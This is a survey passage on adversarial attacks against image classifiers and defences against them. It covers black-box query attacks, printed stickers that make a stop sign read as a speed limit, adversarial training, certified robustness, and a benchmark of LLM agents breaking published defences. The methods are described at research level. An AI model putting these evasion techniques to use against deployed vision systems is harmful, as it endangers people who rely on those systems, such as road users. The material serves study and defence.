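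These results are weaker evidence about commercial products than the company names suggest, because the researchers had trained the Amazon, Google and MetaMind models themselves on a public collection of small greyscale digits. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes the Google service in this experiment, which customers train on their own data, from Google Cloud Vision, which Google trained on large amounts of its own data. Images of the same digit also look much alike, so a few thousand queries easily cover the variation among them.

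Papernot and colleagues offered an explanation of why the examples transfer. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the slopes, so it produces the same altered picture for any two models whose slopes have the same signs. The researchers compared the signs in each substitute with those in the target, using a chi-square statistic that would be around 729 if the two were unrelated. Two random sets of signs scored 596, while the substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813. Both models had learned to respond to many of the same pixels in the same direction, and the agreement was strongest in the middle of the picture, where the digit is. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), some of the same researchers found that examples also transfer between models trained by different techniques, including neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines.

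### Estimating the gradient from scores

Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tried substitute attacks on MNIST and succeeded at best 40.6 per cent of the time when any wrong answer would do, and 26.74 per cent when they chose the answer in advance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the rates were 76.1 and 11.48 per cent.

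Their alternative, zeroth-order optimisation, works on the target directly and needs its scores but not its weights. The attacker raises one pixel value by a tiny amount h and records the loss, then lowers it by h and records the loss again. The slope for that pixel value is approximately

(loss after raising − loss after lowering) / 2h

Chen and colleagues used h = 0.0001. If the loss is 2.3004 after raising a pixel value by h and 2.2996 after lowering it by h, the slope is 0.0008 / 0.0002 = 4. With slopes for enough pixel values, the attacker can proceed almost as in a white-box attack.

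The difficulty is the number of queries. Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, takes pictures with 268,203 values, so estimating one complete gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues reduced this number by updating only 128 values at a time. They also searched for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 colour pixels and enlarged it to the size of the picture, which left only 3,072 values to adjust. They fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9 per cent of 150 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. Each attack estimated up to 192,000 slopes, which required 384,000 queries and about 20 minutes on the researchers' own machine. The changes were about three times as large as those of a white-box attack, but still hard to see.

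A targeted attack on a difficult picture took far more queries. The researchers picked a photograph of a bagel on which their other attack, which needed fewer queries, had failed. They tried to make the network label it "grand piano", a class to which it initially gave a probability of 0.0006 per cent. They first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries, when the probability of "grand piano" was only about 0.6 per cent but the highest of any class.

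### When the model returns only a label

A company can block this attack by returning labels without scores. Changing one pixel by 0.0001 almost never changes the label, so the attacker usually learns nothing about the slope.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) avoided the problem with the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture the model labels differently from the original and makes it look more and more like the original while keeping the model's answer wrong. Earlier attacks started from the original picture and changed it until the label was wrong. If any wrong answer will do, the starting picture can be random noise. To make a model call a cat a Dalmatian, the attacker starts with a photograph of a Dalmatian.

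At each step, the attacker makes a small random move sideways, keeping the same distance from the original picture, and then a small move towards the original. If the model still mislabels the new picture, the attacker keeps it, and otherwise goes back to the previous one. The picture moves along the decision boundary and gradually gets closer to the original. The attacker also adjusts the size of the moves. Close to a nearly flat boundary, about half of all sideways moves should leave the label wrong, so a much lower share means the moves are too large.

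After about 10,000 queries in the Dalmatian example, people could see only a cat, but the model still classified the picture as a Dalmatian. Making the change as small as possible took far more queries, an average of 1.2 million per picture for ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. The final changes were about as small as those from the best white-box attacks of the time.

Brendel and colleagues then attacked two online models from the company Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities. Unlike the digit models in the earlier tests, these were finished products, and the researchers had never seen their training data. The attack worked, but the models were harder to fool than the ImageNet classifiers. For a few logos, such as Shell's, the changes were as small as before. Most of the others had a mean squared change at least 10,000 times larger, and some had slightly visible noise.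 The researchers show five examples for each model but give no success rate.

### Query counts then and now

Label-only attacks have since come to need far fewer queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, start from a pattern based on the frequencies in the original picture, which puts them closer to the boundary than random noise does. They then flip whole groups of pixels between brighter and darker instead of searching at random. Against ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, about 13 of 255 brightness levels, they succeeded on 66 per cent of pictures within 100 queries and on 97.5 per cent within 1,000. With the 1,000-query limit, the median successful attack took 36 queries. They also report needing only 10 to 20 queries on commercial image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu.

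Targeted attacks remain difficult. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) made an ImageNet classifier give the chosen answer for 40.2 per cent of pictures, using up to 5,000 queries and a much larger perturbation budget (ε = 0.2). The main problem was finding any direction that led to the target class. Starting from 30 photographs of that class instead of one raised the success rate to 77.4 per cent.

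| Attack | Model's output | Wrong answer | Pictures | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | Label | Any | Digits | 800 in all, to train the substitute | 88.94% (Google), 96.19% (Amazon) |
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | Scores | Any | ImageNet | Up to 384,000 per picture | 88.9% |
| Brendel and colleagues, 2017 | Label | Any | ImageNet | About 1.2 million per picture | Ran until the change stopped shrinking |
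| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Label | Any | ImageNet | Up to 1,000 per picture | 97.5% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | Label | Chosen | ImageNet | Up to 5,000 per picture | 40.2% |

The drop from 1.2 million queries to 36 exaggerates the progress, because the two attacks stop at different points. Brendel and colleagues kept querying until they could not make the change to the input any smaller, while Liu and colleagues stopped as soon as the change was within a set size limit. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), Xu, Cheng and colleagues, who still look for the smallest possible change, call the number of queries prohibitive and a major obstacle to practical use.

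Attackers can also combine the two approaches. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradients of substitute models as a first guess and corrects it with queries to the target. Even a substitute too poor for a transfer attack can reduce the number of queries needed.

### Why secret weights protect little

A model's decision boundary determines which pictures it misclassifies. An attacker who has the weights can calculate where the boundary lies, and anyone who can use the model can find it more slowly from the labels it returns. A company can't withhold those labels from its customers without making the service useless.

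For the same reason, building a model with useless gradients, which Papernot and colleagues call gradient masking, doesn't help much. One such method, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first one, which leaves the second with gradients close to zero around ordinary pictures. The fast gradient sign method failed when Papernot and colleagues applied it directly to a distilled network, but succeeded when they trained an ordinary substitute and used its gradients instead. The Boundary Attack uses no gradients, and on MNIST it needed only slightly larger changes for a distilled network than for a normal one.

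Keeping a model secret forces the attacker to send queries, which a company can charge for, limit or check for suspicious patterns. But Papernot and colleagues point out that several users working together can split the queries. Detectors that store earlier queries are also unreliable. Liu and colleagues report that one such detector, Blacklight, caught none of their attacks. An attacker with a good enough substitute model doesn't have to query the target at all, and researchers have since reported attacks that transfer to commercial vision-language models.

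How a model was trained can protect it much more than keeping its weights secret. With 5,000 queries and ε = 0.03, Yuan and colleagues made an ordinary CIFAR-10 network give the answer they chose for 81 per cent of pictures, but an adversarially trained one did so for only 5.7 per cent. Stronger attacks can still succeed against defended models. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, tested targeted attacks on defended ImageNet models. Some label-only methods failed on every picture, while others succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. The score-based attacks took from a few thousand to 40,000 queries, and in several cases the defence mainly increased the number of queries needed.

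### Printed photographs and eyeglass frames

All of these attacks assume that the model receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose, which rarely happens when the input comes from a camera. Suppose an attacker makes one pixel of a picture two levels brighter and its neighbour two levels darker, then prints it. From further away, the camera merges the two into one pixel, and the changes cancel out. If the camera moves slightly to the side, each change lands on a neighbouring pixel, where it may push the score the wrong way. An attack that relies on thousands of small changes with the right signs could easily fail in these ways.

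According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Kurakin and colleagues were the first to demonstrate an attack in the real world, in 2016. They printed altered photographs, took pictures of the prints, and found that a classifier still misclassified many of those pictures.

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, published the same year, Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with patterned eyeglass frames. Frames can carry strong colours, which a camera picks up more easily than a faint change to the whole picture, without looking out of place to other people. They also stay in the same position on the face, so the pattern moves with the wearer.

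A road sign is harder to attack because the camera is moving. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), by Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois, argued that changes in distance and angle defeat the attack. A car approaching a stop sign records it many times, first as a few pixels and then as a large shape seen increasingly from the side. An altered sign that works from one spot may fool the model in a few frames, but the car can rely on the others.

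### Optimising over many views

Athalye and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replied with a method that takes the changing view into account from the start. They call it Expectation Over Transformation. Let t stand for one way in which the picture might change before it reaches the model, such as a rotation, a different distance or dimmer light, and let T be the range of changes the attacker expects. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

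average over t in T of log P(target class | t(x′))

while keeping

average over t in T of distance(t(x′), t(x)) ≤ ε

The first line rewards a picture that the model assigns to the target class from many views. The second limits how different the altered object looks from the original after both are transformed, as a camera would see them. The attacker cannot calculate the average over every possible view, so at each step they draw some views at random, compute the gradient for each, and adjust the picture using the average gradient.

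The new method can choose a different pattern from the ordinary attack. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from straight ahead but 0.01 from the left and from the right, while a second gives it 0.6 from all three positions. An attacker who considered only the view from straight ahead would choose the first. The new method compares the average logarithms of the probabilities, which are about −3.07 for the first pattern and −0.51 for the second, so it chooses the second. The logarithm penalises failures heavily, so a pattern that fails completely from some angles scores badly even if it is nearly perfect from others.

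For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues counted rendering a 3D shape into an image as part of the transformation. They kept the shape, searched for surface colours that would mislead a classifier from many viewpoints, and then printed the object. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, describes the best-known result, a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in most cases, even from different angles. The pattern also worked despite a reasonable amount of rotation and changes in lighting.

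The turtle is convincing evidence that a changing viewpoint is not enough to defeat the attack. However, the method prepares the object only for the kinds of change the attacker has included in T, which may not cover an unusual reflection or a dirty lens. It also needs gradients, so an attacker without the model has to work with a substitute or estimate them through queries.

### Patches

An adversarial patch is one small printed pattern designed to mislead the classifier when placed in almost any scene. The attacker optimises it with the same averaging, over many photographs as well as over positions, sizes and rotations of the patch. Someone else can then print the pattern and lay it next to an object without knowing anything about the scene or the model.

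The attacker gives up subtlety in exchange. Pixels within the patch can take any value, and those outside it don't change. In the earlier linear classifier example, changing all 150,528 inputs by one brightness level moved the score by about 5.9. A patch that covers 5 per cent of the picture contains only about 7,500 inputs, but with the same average weight of 0.01, changing each by half the range from black to white can move the score by 7,500 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 37. Real networks don't stay linear over such large changes, but the calculation shows why a small patch can have more effect than a faint change to the whole picture. Strong contrasts are also more likely to survive printing and photography.

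People can easily see a patch, although they may take it for a decoration. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes putting a sticker with carefully placed dots on the camera instead of marking the scene. The attacker then needs access to the camera.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, aiming to make a classifier classify it as a speed-limit sign. The stickers were conspicuous but covered only part of the sign. The researchers designed them with an algorithm called Robust Physical Perturbations, which searches for changes that keep working under different physical conditions, including different viewpoints.

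There was no standard way to test physical attacks, so the researchers proposed a two-stage test. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign under controlled conditions, and the classifier gave the intended wrong answer for 100 per cent of the pictures. In the field, they filmed the sign from a moving vehicle, and the classifier gave the intended wrong answer for 84.8 per cent of the video frames. The field test directly addressed the objection about distance and angle. A majority vote over those frames would have produced the wrong sign.

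However, the researchers tested a road-sign classifier of a standard research design on photographs and video frames. They did not test a vehicle's driving system. A real system also has to find the sign in the scene, and it may compare successive frames or use map data before deciding whether to brake. Researchers later tested production vehicles.

### Why a detector is harder to fool

A road-sign classifier is useful only if something else has already found the sign. An object detector finds each object in the whole street scene, draws a box around it and labels it.

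The group at Illinois tested the altered stop signs on standard detectors and reported the result in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). The researchers who made the stickers shared their data and commented on the manuscript, so the two groups did not disagree about which images to test.

Two features of detectors help explain the difference. First, a detector considers many overlapping boxes of different sizes and positions, and it needs only one correct box to report a stop sign. To hide the sign, the attacker has to spoil every box that covers it well. Second, as Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) emphasise in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, a detector has to find its own box and can't place it very accurately, so the adversarial pattern is likely to be out of position when the detector labels the contents. With a classifier, the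 attacker has a much better idea of how the sign will fill the picture.

The group was right to include "currently" in its earlier title. Two months later, Lu and colleagues presented an attack that fooled two widely used detectors, Faster RCNN and YOLO. The attack worked across whole video sequences when they altered the frames digitally, and they also made physical objects that fooled the detectors. But it required large changes, unlike the faint alterations that had made adversarial examples famous.

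## 2016–2026: Making models resist altered inputs

A model at inference has to classify whatever input it receives, so a defence has to hold for every change within the attacker's budget. For example, a small colour picture may have 3,072 values. If the budget lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8 brightness levels, each value has 17 possible levels, and the number of possible pictures has nearly 3,800 digits. The defender can test only a tiny share of these pictures, and the attack succeeds if the model misclassifies any one of them.

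The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that an attack can only give an upper limit on a model's robustness. If an attack fails on 90 per cent of pictures, those pictures may have no adversarial examples within the budget, or the attack may have failed to find them. Proving that none exist is much harder. Most designers of defences relied on attacks, many of which were too weak.

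### Defensive distillation

In its first tests, defensive distillation cut the success rate of a targeted attack on handwritten digits from 91 to 0.5 per cent. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), two of its designers, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that it gave almost no protection.

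The defence changes the softmax, the final step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. With a score z for each class and a constant T, called the temperature, the formula is

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

An ordinary network uses T = 1, and a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
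2. Relabel the training pictures with the first network's probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same size on the new labels, also at T = 100.
4. Set T back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Suppose there are only two classes, and an ordinary network's score for the correct one is 3 higher than for the other. That lead gives the correct class a probability of about 95 per cent. The second network has to learn a lead of 300 to produce the same probability at T = 100, because the softmax divides the lead by 100. Step 4 removes the division but leaves the lead at 300, so the wrong class now has a probability of about exp(−300), or 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. That is too small for the usual 32-bit number format, so the computer stores zero. The slopes of the loss are proportional to that probability, so they also become zero and give a gradient-based attack no direction in which to change the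 input.

Carlini and Wagner found this growth in real networks. The scores for a digit had an average total size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

However, the decision boundary had hardly moved. It lies where two classes tie, and multiplying every lead by 100 doesn't change where the lead is zero. The adversarial examples still existed, but the first tests had not found them because of a rounding error.

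Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T before computing the gradient, which restored the gradient to a normal size. With this and two other small changes, the attack made the distilled network give the chosen wrong answer for 96.4 per cent of digits, changing about 36 pixels in each. The same attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time on an ordinary network, although the comparison is slightly unfair because they had tuned it for distilled ones. The fast gradient sign method kept failing on distilled networks even after the division, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why.

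The next month, they presented three stronger attacks, one for each of the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ measures. All three succeeded on every picture tested, with or without distillation. On digits, the average ℓ2 change was 2.2 for distilled networks and 1.76 for ordinary ones, so distillation made the attacker's task only slightly harder.

### Detectors and hidden gradients

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect altered pictures before they reach it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers published over the previous year and bypassed all of them. Many detectors missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. To bypass the others, the attacker had to design the attack to fool the detector too. A detector is a second classifier with its own score, so the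 attacker can search for a picture that lowers that score and also misleads the first classifier.

By 2018, designers routinely tested their defences with attacks that take many gradient steps. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers all claimed that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven worked by making the gradient useless. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the budgets the designers had chosen.

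Thermometer encoding is a defence that does this by accident. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A change from 0.66 to 0.69 doesn't change the row, so the slope is zero. A change from 0.69 to 0.71 flips a digit, but the gradient at 0.69 is still zero. Its designers wanted to make the network less linear, since linearity was the leading explanation for adversarial examples. They also built an attack for the encoded values, and the network kept 50 per cent accuracy against it on CIFAR-10.

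Athalye and colleagues got around the problem by using two versions of the encoding. They ran the picture through the real one to get the network's output, but computed the gradient as if each digit rose smoothly from 0 to 1. The resulting slopes are slightly wrong, but following them for many steps still moves the picture across the boundary, and robust accuracy fell to zero. The same method works on defences that clean up a picture first, for example with JPEG compression. Because the cleaned picture is nearly the same as the original, the attacker computes the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing.

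Other defences added randomness. One resized each picture by a random amount and padded it with a random border. Its designers thought an attack that covered every possible variation would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over a random sample of variations at each step of their attack, the same method that had made a classifier mistake a printed turtle for a rifle from many angles. This reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to zero.

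| Defence | What it does | Pictures | Accuracy in its designers' tests | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each value into ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Rebuild the picture, for instance from patches of clean ones | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
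| Random resizing and padding | Changes size and position at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

The designers could have noticed some of these problems. When they combined thermometer encoding with training on adversarial examples, they measured 80 per cent robust accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67 per cent on examples transferred from a different network. An attacker who knows less should never do better, so the white-box attack must have missed some adversarial examples. The adaptive attack brought the accuracy down to 30 per cent, below the roughly 50 per cent that such training achieved alone. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, including that a single gradient step may work better than many, or that an attack may still fail on some pictures when the budget is unlimited.

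An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. After 2018 it became standard for designers to test their defences against one in their papers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning.

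### Training on the worst case

Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove the claims of two of the nine defences. Both used adversarial training, in which the network learns to give adversarial examples their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed this, using the fast gradient sign method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that lasted.

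Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each picture with the worst loss the attacker can cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ [ maximum of loss(h_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) over all δ with no value larger than ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent:

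1. Start from the original picture or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range from black to white. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

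Suppose a pixel starts at 100, the budget is 8 levels and each step is 3 levels. If the slope is positive for three rounds, the value goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. By now the rest of the picture has changed as well, and the slope for this pixel may have become negative, in which case the fourth round moves it to 105. The fast gradient sign method would have jumped to 108 and stayed there. (Strictly speaking, the procedure climbs, because it makes the loss larger, but the name has stuck.)

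The program then updates the weights as if the altered picture were an ordinary training picture. The worst picture changes whenever the weights do, but Madry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, to justify ignoring that change when calculating the update. Under the theorem, the slope of the worst-case loss equals the slope of the ordinary loss at the worst-case picture. The theorem assumes a smooth function and the true worst case, but most networks have kinks, and projected gradient descent may miss the worst picture. Even so, Madry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss fell consistently during training.

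Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the attack used to generate its examples. A network trained on examples from a weak attack can learn to defeat just that attack, for instance by making its own gradient point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues give this as the reason thermometer encoding did poorly with adversarial training, since the special attack for encoded values was weak.

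### Robust accuracy and its price

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks defended image classifiers by a common test, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. It accepts only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at inference, to exclude defences that merely hide the gradient. The RobustBench table from late 2020 shows why a common test was needed. Four defences from 2019 and 2020, two of them published at major conferences, had robust accuracies between 0 and 1.35 per cent, while the three-year-old model by Madry and colleagues had 44.04 per cent.

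In the RobustBench model list of May 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 brightness levels. It classifies 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Under attack, it therefore misclassifies about one picture in four, including those it gets wrong unaltered. The highest robust accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 84.97 per cent.

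Results for ImageNet are worse even though the usual budget is half as large (4/255). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 46.69 per cent for the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench. A chart caption in the paper gives 64 per cent for the best model, but this figure is uncertain because the paper's captions don't always match its tables.

Even the CIFAR-10 figures are somewhat uncertain. Bunzel reports 75.28 per cent for one model, which would make it the best, but the RobustBench list gives it 73.10. A stronger attack may explain the difference, since Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks that find more errors than AutoAttack.

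Adversarial training with seven rounds of projected gradient descent takes about eight times as long as ordinary training, because each update of the weights needs eight gradient computations instead of one. Other methods need less computation, and one from 2020 reached 43.21 per cent with a smaller network than Madry and colleagues had used.

It also makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. How much less depends on the comparison:

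- Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of exactly the same design. The robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.
- The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65 per cent on ordinary pictures. The best ordinary model of any design reaches 99.5 per cent.
- RobustBench lists an ordinary network with 94.78 per cent accuracy and zero robust accuracy. An adversarially trained network of the same design, which also learned from computer-generated pictures, has 92.44 per cent and 67.31 per cent.

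The last comparison suggests that the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures has shrunk to two or three percentage points when the defender has plenty of extra training data. But a company could instead have used the best ordinary model, which misclassifies only 0.5 per cent of unaltered pictures. The most robust model misclassifies 6.32 per cent, nearly 13 times as many. This is a serious argument against using the defence in a road-sign recogniser that may never be attacked.

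Robustness to one kind of change also doesn't carry over reliably to others. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection under other measures. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4 per cent right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22 and 38.8 per cent. Adversarial training helps on average across all the kinds of distortion in the test collection, but the lower accuracy in fog would matter for driving.

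### Patterns that people don't notice

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues offered an influential explanation of why resisting tiny input changes reduces a model's accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argued that ordinary training teaches a network to use any pattern that predicts the label, so along with ears and wheels it learns non-robust features, which are faint, useful patterns that an attacker can easily reverse.

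To test this, the researchers took training photographs from CIFAR-10 and picked a new class at random for each one. They altered each photograph very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it the new class, then saved it with that class as its label. For example, a photograph of a dog might be altered until the network classified it as a cat, then labeled "cat". To a person, the new collection consists of photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network only on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

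The new network classified most of the ordinary test photographs correctly, although the visible content of the pictures it learned from had no connection with their labels. If the adversarial changes were meaningless noise, it should have done no better than guessing. It must have learned about cats from those faint changes, so they contained patterns that real photographs of cats also have.

The explanation accounts for two earlier findings. Adversarial examples transfer because networks trained separately on similar pictures learn the same faint patterns. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy because it stops the network from using patterns that an attacker could reverse, even if they are useful on unaltered inputs.

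This explanation doesn't cover every case. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them in the same way learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit faults in one particular network.

### Does scale help?

Larger models and larger training sets have helped models resist altered inputs. The best accuracy under attack on RobustBench rose from 65.87 per cent in 2020 to 70.69 per cent in 2023 with a network of the same size, mostly because of more and better computer-generated training images.

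Larger networks also improve robustness, but slowly. The paper that set the 2023 record applied the same training method to networks of two sizes. The larger had about seven times as many weights and reached a robust accuracy of 70.69 per cent, compared with 67.31 per cent for the smaller. If every further sevenfold increase added the same 3.4 points, reaching 90 per cent would take a network tens of thousands of times the size of the larger one. This is a crude extrapolation from two models, but a more careful study reached a similar conclusion.

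The present record comes from that study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues. In 2024, they fitted formulas for how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size, the amount of training data and the quality of generated pictures. They found that earlier record holders had used computing power inefficiently, and they beat those results with less of it. But their formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off at about 90 per cent, and that getting much closer to that limit by scale alone is impractical.

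They also showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90 per cent too. In pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8 levels sometimes makes the object unrecognisable or turns it into something else. The original label is then no longer right, and a model's disagreement with it shouldn't count as an error. So 100 per cent is the wrong target for this test, but the best model is still about 16 points below the estimated human level.

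Scale has not yet closed that gap, despite hopes that it soon would. The leading CIFAR-10 models in the May 2026 list all date from 2024 or earlier.

### Proofs instead of attacks

Certified robustness means a proof that no change within a stated size alters the model's answer on a given input. Such a proof would end the cycle of defences and adaptive attacks. Randomised smoothing is the certification method that works best on large networks, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight robustness guarantee for it in 2019.

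The defender makes many copies of the incoming picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and classifies them all. The answer is the class with the most votes. If p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and p₂ is the probability for the runner-up, no change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For instance, a normally distributed value falls below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean 90 per cent of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

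If σ is 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the model classifies 90 per cent of the noisy copies of a sign as "stop" and 10 per cent as "speed limit", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

If the boundary between the two classes is straight and 90 per cent of the noisy copies land on the "stop" side, the original picture lies 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, which is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. An attacker who moves the picture halfway there still leaves at least 74 per cent of the votes for "stop". Moving it the full 0.64 produces a tie. A real network's boundary is curved, but Cohen and colleagues proved that a straight one is the worst case for the defender among all boundaries with the same 90–10 split. The proof makes no assumption about the network or the attack, so the guarantee does not rely on hidden gradients and also holds against adaptive attacks.

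The guarantee has several limits:

- It promises that the answer won't change, which isn't the same as being right. A smoothed model can be certifiably wrong.
- It covers changes measured by ℓ2. A haze that shifts all 3,072 values of a small picture by the same amount reaches an ℓ2 size of 0.64 at about 3 brightness levels, well short of the 8 levels in the RobustBench test. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the limit is less than half a level.
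- Stickers and patches are far outside it. A patch that changes 7,500 values by half the range from black to white has an ℓ2 size of about 43. A slight rotation can also be a large change by this measure.
- It says nothing about poisoned training data, which calls for other defences, such as filtering.

The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the defender has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies. If the network classifies all of 100 copies as "stop", a defender who wants to be 99.9 per cent sure can only conclude that p₁ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. With 100,000 copies all classified as "stop", the radius is 1.91, but a car can't classify that many copies of every camera frame. If the classifications stay the same, more noise gives a larger radius, but it also hides details that the network needs, so ordinary accuracy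 falls.

Formal verification tries to prove a property of the network itself, without noise or votes. Most networks consist of weighted sums and simple switches that pass a value on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. If the position of every switch were fixed, the network would be a linear function and the proof would be easy. But small changes to the picture can flip many switches, and the verifier may have to consider every combination. With 50 switches that could be in either position, there are about a million billion combinations, and a large image classifier has far more than 50.

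Faster verifiers instead calculate a range for each value in the network. The range always contains the true value but is often too wide. Suppose two values inside the network are both equal to the same pixel, which can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but a verifier that tracks each range separately concludes that it could be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and the verifier ends up unable to prove that a safe network is safe. Designers can train networks so that the ranges stay narrow, but these networks tend to be small or less accurate. Like smoothing, verification covers only changes of up to a stated size to one particular picture. It can't cover everything that a driver would still recognise as a stop sign, because no formula describes all of it.

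### Agents that break defences

Most published defences come without a proof that they work, so they have to be tested by attacking them, which takes skill. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents built on large language models could do this. To assemble a set of defences, they tried to run the code from 211 suitable papers and got 46 working, which yielded 51 implementations. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions. The researchers also included 24 simplified defences from a course for students.

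An agent received the code of a defence, 1,000 pictures and a budget, and had to produce altered pictures. It succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its original level. The researchers split the work into four tasks: run the model, make it possible to compute a gradient, take one gradient step, and extend that to many steps.

In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on real code used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 implementations. It got 31 to run in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22 and made a single-step attack work on 13. The agents often failed where human designers had fooled themselves, because they followed a useless gradient without detecting the problem. None broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions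 that version didn't have.

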